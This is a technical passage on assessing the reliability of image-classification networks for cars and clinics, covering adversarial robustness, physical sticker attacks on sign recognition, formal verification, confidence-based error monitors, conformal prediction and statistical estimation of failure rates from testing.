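The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training images. These are results for some of the strongest networks. The CIFAR collections contain tiny photographs in 10 or 100 classes.

| Benchmark | ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (CNN) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
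| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (CNN) | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ResNet-101 (CNN) | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L (transformer) | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench, and the ImageNet figures from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Undefended networks usually score close to zero on these tests, so adversarial training helps a lot. But even the best CIFAR-10 network fails on more than a quarter of the images. Progress has also been slow: that network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on the leaderboard.

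Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. Under the limits in the table, the average loss in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two models did better than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

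Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common attacks are. The adversarially trained ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack, while their ordinary counterparts averaged about 81.6% on unaltered images. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of all images. Attacked images are far rarer than that on any road. However, this calculation treats all errors as equal, and an attacker can choose the sign where an error is most dangerous. Adversarial training may also make networks more vulnerable to hardware faults. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) found that it made a small CNN for handwritten digits more sensitive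 to faults in the weights.

### Stickers on road signs

An attacker in the street can put a sticker on an object but can't adjust every pixel by 8 levels. The sticker can change a small area of the image by any amount, but it has to work from many distances and angles. Researchers have repeatedly shown in the laboratory that such stickers can fool networks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, describes attacks on four sign-recognition networks using printed patches that follow the edge of a sign.

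In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well such stickers work on production cars. They used four 2023 or 2024 car models from major brands and rebuilt three published attacks that hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Since manufacturers keep their networks secret, the researchers designed each sticker on one of two public detectors and hoped it would also fool the car.

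In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, the attack had no effect in any of three runs. The other two combinations worked every time, and both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of the stickers on unfamiliar networks. Laboratory results also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never worked, while one with a published rate of 18.9% was among the two that always did.

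Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach. If it succeeds 90% of the time in each of ten independent detection attempts, the car misses the sign in only 35% of approaches. A fake sign needs only one detection, so a 10% chance per attempt gives it a 65% chance overall. When the researchers recalculated earlier results this way, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

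Memory of stop signs can't be the whole explanation, though. The car that the stickers fooled had this memory, and every attack failed on the one car without it. A simpler reason is probably that a sticker designed for one network often doesn't work on another.

The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, but at 25 mph it takes less than five, so on a real street a sticker would have to work for a much shorter time. Three runs is also a small sample, since a sticker that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. The results are good evidence that these attacks don't work generally, but they don't show that any particular car is safe from them.

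They also concern signs, and storing a sign's location is more useful to a car than storing a pedestrian's, because signs stay in one place. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone in an approaching car filmed a person wearing an A4 sheet on their chest. The detector found the person with a score above 0.9 when the sheet was blank and failed completely when the attack pattern was printed on it. This was a research detector that was not connected to radar or brakes. For the example car, the assessor would need to repeat the test with the complete system and count misses as the requirement defines them.

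### Proving that no small change matters

If a search finds no harmful change to an input, one may still exist. Formal verification can settle the question by calculating bounds on the network's output for every input in a stated set.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. For one neuron, the rule is

output range = original output ± ε × (sum of the weights' absolute values)

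The toy filter has three weights of −1, three of 1 and three of 0, so the sum is 6. If every pixel may change by up to 1 unit, the output of 24 can lie anywhere from 18 to 30. The other large output, 22, ranges from 16 to 28, and the two small ones never exceed 5. The pooled value must therefore lie between 18 and 30. The last layer turns this range into a range for each score:

| Value | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
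| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled value | 18 to 30 | 12 to 36 |
| Pedestrian | 3.1 to 4.9 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Cyclist | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Empty road | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

For ε = 1, the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for either other class, which proves that no change of this size can alter the answer. For ε = 2, the ranges for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" overlap, so the proof fails, even though the answer is safe up to 2.5. The method compares the lowest pedestrian score, which needs a pooled value of 12, with the highest cyclist score, which needs 36. The pooled value can't be both at once, but the method doesn't account for this because it computes each score's range separately.

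Interval arithmetic loses more of the dependencies between values at every layer, so its bounds loosen with depth. Suppose a neuron subtracts two copies of a value that lies between 18 and 30. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −12 to 12. If each later layer subtracts two copies of the previous result, the range doubles each time and reaches ±6,144 by the tenth layer, although the true value is still 0.

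Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into cases. In the toy network, the tool can treat pooled values from 12 to 24 and from 24 to 36 separately. In the lower half, "pedestrian" scores at least 2.2 and "cyclist" at most 2.0. In the upper half, "pedestrian" scores at least 4.0 and "cyclist" at most 2.6. Every allowed image falls into one of these halves, so this proves that "pedestrian" always scores higher than "cyclist".

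Tools for larger networks often split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, because ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits can produce about a billion. The tool therefore drops a case as soon as its bounds settle it. The leading tools also carry linear formulas from layer to layer instead of intervals, which preserves many of the relationships between values that intervals lose. In the toy network, the pedestrian score minus the cyclist score is 0.1 × the pooled value − 0.4. For ε = 2 this is at least 0.8, which proves without any split that the pedestrian score stays higher.

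Engineers can also design the network so that its output changes only slowly as the input changes. In the toy network, the gap between "pedestrian" and "empty road" is 3.0 and shrinks by at most 1.2 per unit of brightness, so no brightness change below 2.5 units can close it. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters. As the networks grew, ordinary accuracy rose but the share of images with a proof fell, and the researchers added synthetic training images to counter that drop.

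### What verification tools can handle

The yearly verification competition gives a good picture of the state of the art. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools from eleven teams, up from eight teams in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are its results on some of the image networks:

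| Networks | Parameters | Time per task | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Road-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The success with VGG16 shows that size alone no longer rules out verification, although some of those 18 properties allow changes to only one pixel. The road-sign networks have far fewer parameters, most of them binary. Two of the three classify over 95% of German signs correctly, yet no tool proved any of the three robust around any test image, even for changes of one brightness level.

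The percentages don't measure how robust networks are in general, because several benchmarks leave out the easy images. Leaving them out also exaggerates the benefit of branch-and-bound. A deliberately simple tool that calculates bounds but never splits proved only 544 properties.

One benchmark close to the pedestrian problem uses a reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector on images of 52×52 pixels. The verifier must prove that at least one box still detects the same object with a sufficient score. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but a car's detector uses a far larger network on far larger images.

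Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to size ε changes the result. A seven-layer CNN trained to be easy to verify had a certified accuracy of 66.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%. At 8/255, certified accuracy for this type of network fell to 35.5% and ordinary accuracy to 57.2%. The best network on the leaderboard correctly classifies 73.7% of images under attacks of that size, but without a proof, so requiring one currently means accepting a much weaker network.

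Time limits can also make networks hard to compare. A wider version of the CNN had a certified accuracy of 60.3% at 2/255, but the tool ran out of time on another 14.3% of images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one, so these results don't show which is more robust.

### What a proof leaves open

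A proof covers one property for one set of inputs. The property is usually that the network's answer stays the same across the set, and that answer can still be wrong. If the toy network mistakes a lamp post for a pedestrian, a tool can prove that it makes the same mistake on every input in the set.

The set of inputs a proof covers is usually a small neighbourhood around one image. If the stripe in the toy patch moves one pixel to the left, some pixels change by 7 units, but the answer is safe only for changes up to 2.5. Such a proof likewise doesn't cover a pedestrian taking a step. One benchmark covers camera movement instead of independent pixel changes, but only movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

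Proofs can cover much more when a network has few inputs. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has five inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. The properties to be proved cover whole ranges of encounters, and three tools settled all 186. To get a similar result for images, researchers have connected the network under test to an image generator with five adjustable inputs, including the distance to the car in front. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, so its value depends on how closely those images resemble real streets.

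Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. Rounding can change the answer near a decision boundary, and Ladner and colleagues had to introduce a special category for counterexamples that depend on differences of up to 0.0001. The assessor should therefore ask for a proof about the quantized network that will be deployed. Even that proof holds only if the weights are intact, so it does not cover bit flips.

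Finally, the tool itself can be wrong. The judges recorded incorrect results or invalid counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner and 955 from a tool with a late bug. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, had none. An assessor can reduce this risk by running two independently written tools. There is also a growing body of research on proofs that a separate program can check.

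### Small changes and everyday reliability

The error rate under attack is an upper limit on the everyday error rate only if everyday changes to pixels are smaller than ε. Some engineers use it as a limit for dust, lens flare and dim light, but flare can change pixels by 100 levels or more, so a network that withstands changes of 8 levels may still fail. For random noise smaller than ε, the error rate under attack is far higher than the actual error rate, as the one-in-256 chance in the toy network illustrates.

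A better argument is that adversarial training may teach a network to rely on the features people use. Reznik and colleagues cite several studies in which images optimized to influence adversarially trained networks also influenced human judgments. They then tested the idea with 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two robust networks confidently disagree, for example about whether it showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people chose between the two classes.

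The four networks agreed with individual people in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, which the researchers describe as roughly chance. This is weaker evidence of a difference from human vision than it seems, because when two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the person, so their average has to be 50%. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in creating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore share something with human vision but differ from people much more than people differ among themselves. The images were unusual by design, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

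A high robust accuracy is therefore no substitute for tests in real fog or at a new hospital.

Robustness to small changes is still worth requiring where such changes are certain to occur. For the pedestrian detector, the assessor could measure how much sensor noise and video compression alter each pixel, set ε slightly above that, and search a sample of frames for changes within ε that cause failures. If such a change makes the detector miss a pedestrian, noise or compression could cause the same miss without an attacker.

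## Testing whether the network's confidence reveals its errors

Testing can't remove every error, but an error is less dangerous if the system can flag it. A clinic can then send the X-ray to a radiologist, and a car can slow down and take another image. A run-time monitor is a program that decides, for each image, whether to trust the network's answer. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest softmax score (0.844 in the toy network) falls below a threshold. It misses errors with scores above the threshold, so an assessor needs to know how common those are.

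### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the images that it scores at 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). The assessor sorts the test images into bins by score and calculates

ECE = Σ (images in the bin / all images) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images and two bins:

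| Score | Images | Average score | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.8 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 or lower | 400 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so this network's scores are seven percentage points too high on average.

A low ECE is useful if someone will read the score as a probability, but it doesn't show that the score can be used to find errors. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images and gives every image a score of 0.90. Its ECE is zero, yet no threshold separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Another network, also right on 90% of images, might score every right answer at 0.65 and every wrong one at 0.64. Its ECE is about 0.25, but a threshold between the two scores catches every error.

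Real networks show a milder version of this. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) tested two CNNs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. GoogLeNet was better calibrated, with an ECE of 2.82% compared with 5.66% for the much larger H-CNN VGG16. But entropy, which is high when the softmax spreads its probability over several classes, separated right and wrong answers more clearly in the larger network. Ruijs and colleagues suspect that this separation is partly a sign of overfitting, and they consider GoogLeNet more reliable. For a monitor that has to flag errors, however, clear separation is more useful than good calibration.

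Improving calibration can make a confidence monitor worse at detecting errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular calibration methods bring average confidence closer to accuracy but make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. If a supplier reports a low expected calibration error (ECE), an assessor should also ask for a test of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

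### Refusing doubtful cases

In selective prediction, the network answers only if its score reaches a threshold, and people handle the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a network reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 of them wrong:

| Threshold | Passed to people | Answered | Errors left | Error rate among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
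| None | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 750 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |

Refusing the first 100 cases catches 30 errors, the next 150 catches 11, and the last 250 catches five. The four remaining errors all have confidence scores of at least 0.99. Radiologists also make mistakes, and they receive the hardest cases. If they misread ten of the first 100 refused cases, the clinic ends up with 30 errors instead of 20.

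Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Researchers often summarize it by the area under it (AURC), which is the error rate averaged over all thresholds. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC fails key requirements for a summary measure and proposes an alternative, AUGRC. AUGRC counts the remaining errors as a share of all cases, including the refused ones (50, 20, 9 and 4 per 1,000 in the example), which is closer to what a safety requirement limits. Both measures also average over thresholds that nobody would use. A clinic with enough radiologists to review 10% of its X-rays mainly needs the second row of the table.

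The threshold has to be chosen using images that play no part in the final test. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for a ResNet-18 that got 708 of 10,000 small test photographs wrong. It used 1,000 separate labelled images to look for the threshold that accepted the most answers while keeping the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With entropy as the score, the network then answered 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those answers wrong. It refused the other 1,518 images, including about 534 of the 708 it would have got wrong and 984 it would have got right.

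The observed error rate is well below 5% because the procedure must allow for chance in a small sample and for having examined 315 candidate rules. The procedure's guarantee applies only to new images from the same source.

### Other ways to measure doubt

An ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several networks, usually trained from different random seeds. If one network gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the average of 0.6 indicates uncertainty that the first network's score alone would not show. However, five networks need five times the computation of one.

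Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one. Developers normally turn it off afterwards, but in this method they leave it on, run each image through the network many times and average the results. Ruijs and colleagues used 50 runs per image, which would mean 1,500 runs a second for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The method halved GoogLeNet's ECE to 1.37% but hardly changed that of H-CNN VGG16 (5.61%), and both networks became slightly less accurate.

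An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an image differs from the training images, often by comparing activations in one of the last layers. It is meant for cases like a sofa shown to a network that can only answer "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "empty road". But the detector may flag a person in an unusual costume whom the network recognizes, and accept an ordinary pedestrian whom the network mistakes for a cyclist, because unfamiliar images are not always the ones the network gets wrong.

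### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right class. With 999 labelled calibration images and a target of 95%, it works like this:

1. For each calibration image, subtract the softmax probability of the correct class from 1. A high result means that the network gave the correct class little weight.
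2. Sort the 999 results and take the 950th smallest, because 950 is 95% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.90.
3. For a new image, keep every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

The toy network's output was 0.844 for pedestrian, 0.114 for cyclist and 0.042 for empty road, so the set was "pedestrian or cyclist". A monitor can treat any set with more than one class as a reason to hand over.

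The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking with the 999 others. Its result then has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, however bad the network is, although a bad network produces large sets. Random images from one source meet this condition, but images from a new hospital or from the first snowy day after a summer of calibration don't.

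Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all images. If wheelchair users appear in 2% of them, the set could omit the right class for every wheelchair user and the guarantee would still be met.

In the tests by Ruijs and colleagues, both networks reached the promised 95% coverage on 8,000 images from the same source as the calibration images. GoogLeNet produced more than one class for 1,569 images and H-CNN VGG16 for 449, so a monitor based on set size would send 20% of the images to people for review with GoogLeNet and 6% with H-CNN VGG16. GoogLeNet was also less accurate (90% against 93%), which by itself would make its sets larger, although the researchers see the larger sets as healthy caution.

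A prediction set with only one class can still be wrong. At 93% accuracy, H-CNN VGG16 would misclassify about 560 of the 8,000 images. Even if all 449 of its larger sets were for misclassified images, more than 100 errors would still come with a single class and no warning.

### Benchmarks from 2022 to 2024

Until 2022, researchers on calibration, selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection mostly tested their methods separately. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared them on the same networks, with ordinary test images as well as several kinds of distribution shift. These are some of their AURC figures for CNNs, as percentages (lower is better):

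| Monitor | Wildlife photos, same source | Tissue slides, new source | Corrupted photos | Photos of unknown classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest softmax score | 6.2 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 32.1 |
| The same, with Monte Carlo dropout | 5.3 | 15.1 | 26.9 | 31.8 |
| Highest score before softmax | 9.0 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 27.0 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 13.2 | 29.0 | 28.5 |

ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to predict the probability the main network gives the correct class. It did better than the other methods on the tissue slides but far worse on the wildlife photos. The highest score before softmax, a common out-of-distribution detector, was best only for unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the plain softmax score across a realistic range of failures.

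But the softmax score wasn't good enough either. Its AURC was 1.0% on tissue slides from the original source and about 14 times as high on slides from the new source.

The number format can also degrade a monitor. When Jaeger and colleagues computed the softmax with 16-bit numbers, about 42% of one CNN's scores on CIFAR-10 rounded to exactly 1. The monitor could no longer rank those answers against each other, and the AURC rose from 0.56% to 0.83%. The monitor, like the network, therefore needs testing in the number format the product will use.

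*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, skin photographs, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. Again, no published method consistently beat the softmax score, although averaging that score over repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout gave the best results overall. The skin network deteriorated most, with its AURC rising from 0.5% on familiar types of lesion to 49.3% on types missing from the training data, where even a strict threshold would have left many errors.

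One monitor outperformed all the others on skin images from a New York hospital but did poorly on images from a hospital in Barcelona. A good result at one new site is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will do at the next. Bungert and colleagues judged the systems not reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use.

The replication study *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* examined three tools from software engineering. SelfChecker compares each layer's activations with those from the training images and raises an alarm if most of the layers it checks indicate a different class from the network's final answer. On CIFAR-10, it caught 64% of a CNN's errors and raised false alarms on 3% of the correct answers. Rejecting the flagged answers reduced the error rate from 19.6% to 8.3%. Prophecy, which learns rules about the activations that accompany errors, caught only 4.9% of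 errors, with 2.3% false alarms. When its training data had a better balance of right and wrong answers, it caught 74%, but false alarms rose to 18%.

The study didn't include the softmax score, so it can't show whether either tool is worth the extra effort. SelfChecker took about 23 minutes to check the test images on a server. If that time covers all 10,000 images, each took 0.14 seconds, four times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. The researchers also had trouble reproducing published results and running the tools on new data. A "positive" meant an error in one tool and wasn't clearly defined in another, so an assessor should ask for the raw counts behind any published rate.

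### What newer work changes

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes a monitor that combines the softmax score with a second measurement. The monitor first removes the main patterns of variation from the network's activations, because the softmax score already reflects most of their information about errors. It then measures how far the remainder is from the remainders for correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Across five networks, three of them pure CNNs, the combined score matched or beat the softmax score alone in 382 of 385 tests under distribution shift.

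The gains were small. For EfficientNet-B4, the CNN with the most room for improvement, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.832 to 0.841. Shin and Kim state that the method can't catch an image that is typical of the wrong class, such as a lamp post that produces the same activations as a pedestrian.

Adding a measure of distance doesn't always help. Gogulapati tried a simpler version, the distance to the centre of the predicted class, and the combined monitor ranked errors worse than softmax alone (0.881 against 0.923 on the same scale). This test used ordinary images, one network and one seed, so the result doesn't contradict Shin and Kim's tests under shift.

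Another way to detect errors is to alter the image slightly and check whether the network's answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes, such as a small rotation or some blur. On clean images, it detected errors less well than the softmax score in every family of networks, and for CNNs it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. They argue that a small change can flip the answer only if the two highest scores were already close, which the softmax score shows without extra computation.

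The method did better on adversarial examples, where the attacker has manipulated the score itself. At a limit of 2/255, it separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. A value below 0.5 means the attacked images tended to get higher softmax scores than the clean ones. An attacker who knows about the method can evade it, though Kalita and Singh found that evading it made attacks succeed much less often. The method also helped with noisy photographs, but not with kinds of shift that were absent when they fitted the monitor.

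Based on the 2026 results, the softmax score is still the baseline that any other monitor has to beat. None of those results shows a monitor that catches nearly all errors under distribution shift at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

### What to require of a monitor

The assessor should ask for two rates at the threshold that the product will use. The miss rate is the share of the network's errors that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct answers that do. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, give the counts needed for both in a test of factory inspection. Their CNN overlooked 19 defective parts and correctly passed 887 sound ones:

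| Monitor | Overlooked defects flagged | Miss rate | Sound parts flagged | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax score below 0.95 | 2 | 89% | 13 | 1.5% |
| Comparison of two heatmaps | 10 | 47% | 64 | 7.2% |
| The same, after exaggerating possible defects | 17 | 11% | 468 | 53% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the softmax score is ineffective, but their comparison is unfair because the heatmap monitor raised about five times as many false alarms. A fair test would raise the softmax threshold until it also flagged 64 sound parts, then count the defects it caught. The sample is also small. With 10 of 19 defects caught, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 29% to 76%. The last monitor misses few defects, but people would have to reinspect more than half of the sound parts.

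As with the Stanford X-rays, a high AUROC can hide these problems. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) describes a defect detector with an average AUROC of 0.974. At its chosen threshold, it caught only 70.7% of small defects on average. That figure ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% depending on the training seed, while the AUROC varied by about 0.006. The two rates therefore need measuring again after every retraining.

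As with alarms for hardware faults, most alarms are false if errors are rare. If a network made only 100 errors in 10,000 images, and SelfChecker still caught 64% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct predictions, it would raise 64 correct alarms and 297 false ones. People may stop taking alarms seriously if about four in five are false.

A missed pedestrian is harder to flag than a wrong class, because the detector reports no box and so there is no score to check. A lower threshold for reporting boxes brings up faint detections, but it doesn't help with a person to whom the network doesn't respond at all. The monitor then needs other information, such as radar, earlier frames or a second network. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) uses a second network in this way for outlining polyps, growths in the bowel.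 The monitor measures how far the two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of the first outline + area of the second)

Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice score of 0.8. The assessor uses the same formula to compare the network's outline with an expert's, and has to decide how much overlap is enough for the outline not to count as a failure. Agreement between two networks is weaker evidence that they are right if both learned from the same images, since both may mistake a lamp post for a pedestrian.

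The most important requirement is to test the monitor on the failures that the earlier tests found, such as pedestrians missed in fog, X-rays misread at a new hospital and answers that changed when someone swapped a marker in the corner. Otherwise the monitor may look good only because the errors it was tested on come from easy conditions.

Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of images in clear weather, and the monitor that checks its confidence scores misses a quarter of those errors. The network then makes undetected errors on 1.25% of images. In fog, the network is wrong on 30% of images. If the monitor still missed a quarter of the errors, 7.5% of images would have undetected errors. But if fog also makes the confidence scores less informative and the monitor misses 60% of the errors, the figure rises to 18%.

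## Estimating a failure rate from test results

A safety requirement limits the failure rate, but a test produces a count, such as two missed pedestrians in 5,000 encounters. The assessor has to work out how high the true rate could be given that count, and allow for differences between the test and everyday use.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a network makes n decisions in a test and gets every one right. If its true probability of failure per decision is b, it had a chance of (1 − b)ⁿ of passing by luck. The assessor wants that chance to be at most 5%:

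(1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b). The top is about −3, and the bottom is about −b when b is small, so

n ≈ 3 / b

Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 decisions without a failure, and showing one below 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million. If the test allows one failure, showing a rate below b takes about 4.7/b decisions, and if it allows two, about 6.3/b. The assessor has to set the number of decisions and allowed failures in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the network passes means accepting bad networks more than 5% of the time. The formula for fault-injection samples is instead used to estimate a share to within a chosen margin.

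Only people who have the disease count towards a network's sensitivity. To show that the network misses fewer than 1% of cases, a clinic has to test it on about 300 patients with the disease without a miss. If 1% of people have the disease, as in the earlier screening example, the clinic has to screen about 30,000 people to find those 300.

As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 95% confidence means that software with a failure rate worse than b would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this network's failure rate is below b, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand. The result applies only to the network that was tested. If the developers retrain it after a failure, the count starts again from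 zero.

### Why video frames are not separate tests

At 30 frames a second, the example car's camera records 300 million frames in about 2,800 hours, or 28 hours per car with a hundred cars. However, the 3/b rule assumes that decisions are independent, and misses tend to cluster in successive frames.

Salako and Zhao describe this clustering with a model by Klotz. It has two parameters: x, the overall probability of failure, and λ, the probability that one failure follows another. The probability of n successes in a row is

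(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, an earlier failure doesn't affect the chance of another, and the formula becomes (1 − x)ⁿ as before. If λ is 1, the network either always works or always fails, and the formula becomes 1 − x, so a test of any length counts as a single decision.

Suppose λ is 0.99 for the pedestrian detector, so that a failure lasts 100 frames on average, or a little over three seconds. The test then needs about 3 / ((1 − λ)b) frames, 100 times as many as if λ were 0. Showing that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per frame would take 30 billion frames, or about 280,000 hours of driving.

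Counting encounters is simpler than counting frames. In each encounter, a pedestrian enters the car's path and the detector either reports the person in time or doesn't. Encounters aren't fully independent either, since a detector that misses one child in a dark school uniform may also miss other children wearing it. The usual argument for independence is that demands on the system are rare and that conditions reset between them. This argument fits the protection system of a nuclear power plant better than a car on a busy street.

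Wrongly assuming that test results are independent is more harmful in long tests than in short ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the assumption gives cautious results at first and increasingly optimistic ones as the tests accumulate. In the worst case Salako and Muhammad calculated for an assessor with some doubt about independence, confidence rises over the first failure-free decisions, then falls towards zero even without a failure. A network with strongly clustered failures would also produce a very long failure-free run if the test had stayed in easy conditions, so more hours on the same sunny streets add less and less evidence.

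### What road testing can reach

Showing that a network fails less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the ISO 26262 limit for the most critical hardware, would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing is impractical for showing such low failure rates in critical software in general.

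*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about 1.1 million hours. Driving that long without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly 300 times the limit. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, but those count only if the simulated images cause failures as often as real ones do. Waymo also kept updating its software, so the same system didn't drive all the miles. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) therefore used models in which reliability changes over time to study how often human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo's tests.

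Looser limits are practical to test. The limit on false braking in the earlier example was 10⁻⁴ per hour, and verifying it takes 30,000 hours of driving without a false braking. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would complete those hours in a month.

### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

An error rate from a test applies to everyday use only if both have the same mix of conditions. The operational profile states how often each condition occurs in use, and the overall rate is

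overall rate = Σ (share of the condition in use × error rate in that condition)

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 2% in rain:

| Where | Encounters in dry weather | Encounters in rain | Overall miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test set | 50% | 50% | 1.05% |
| Dry town | 90% | 10% | 0.29% |
| Rainy town | 60% | 40% | 0.86% |

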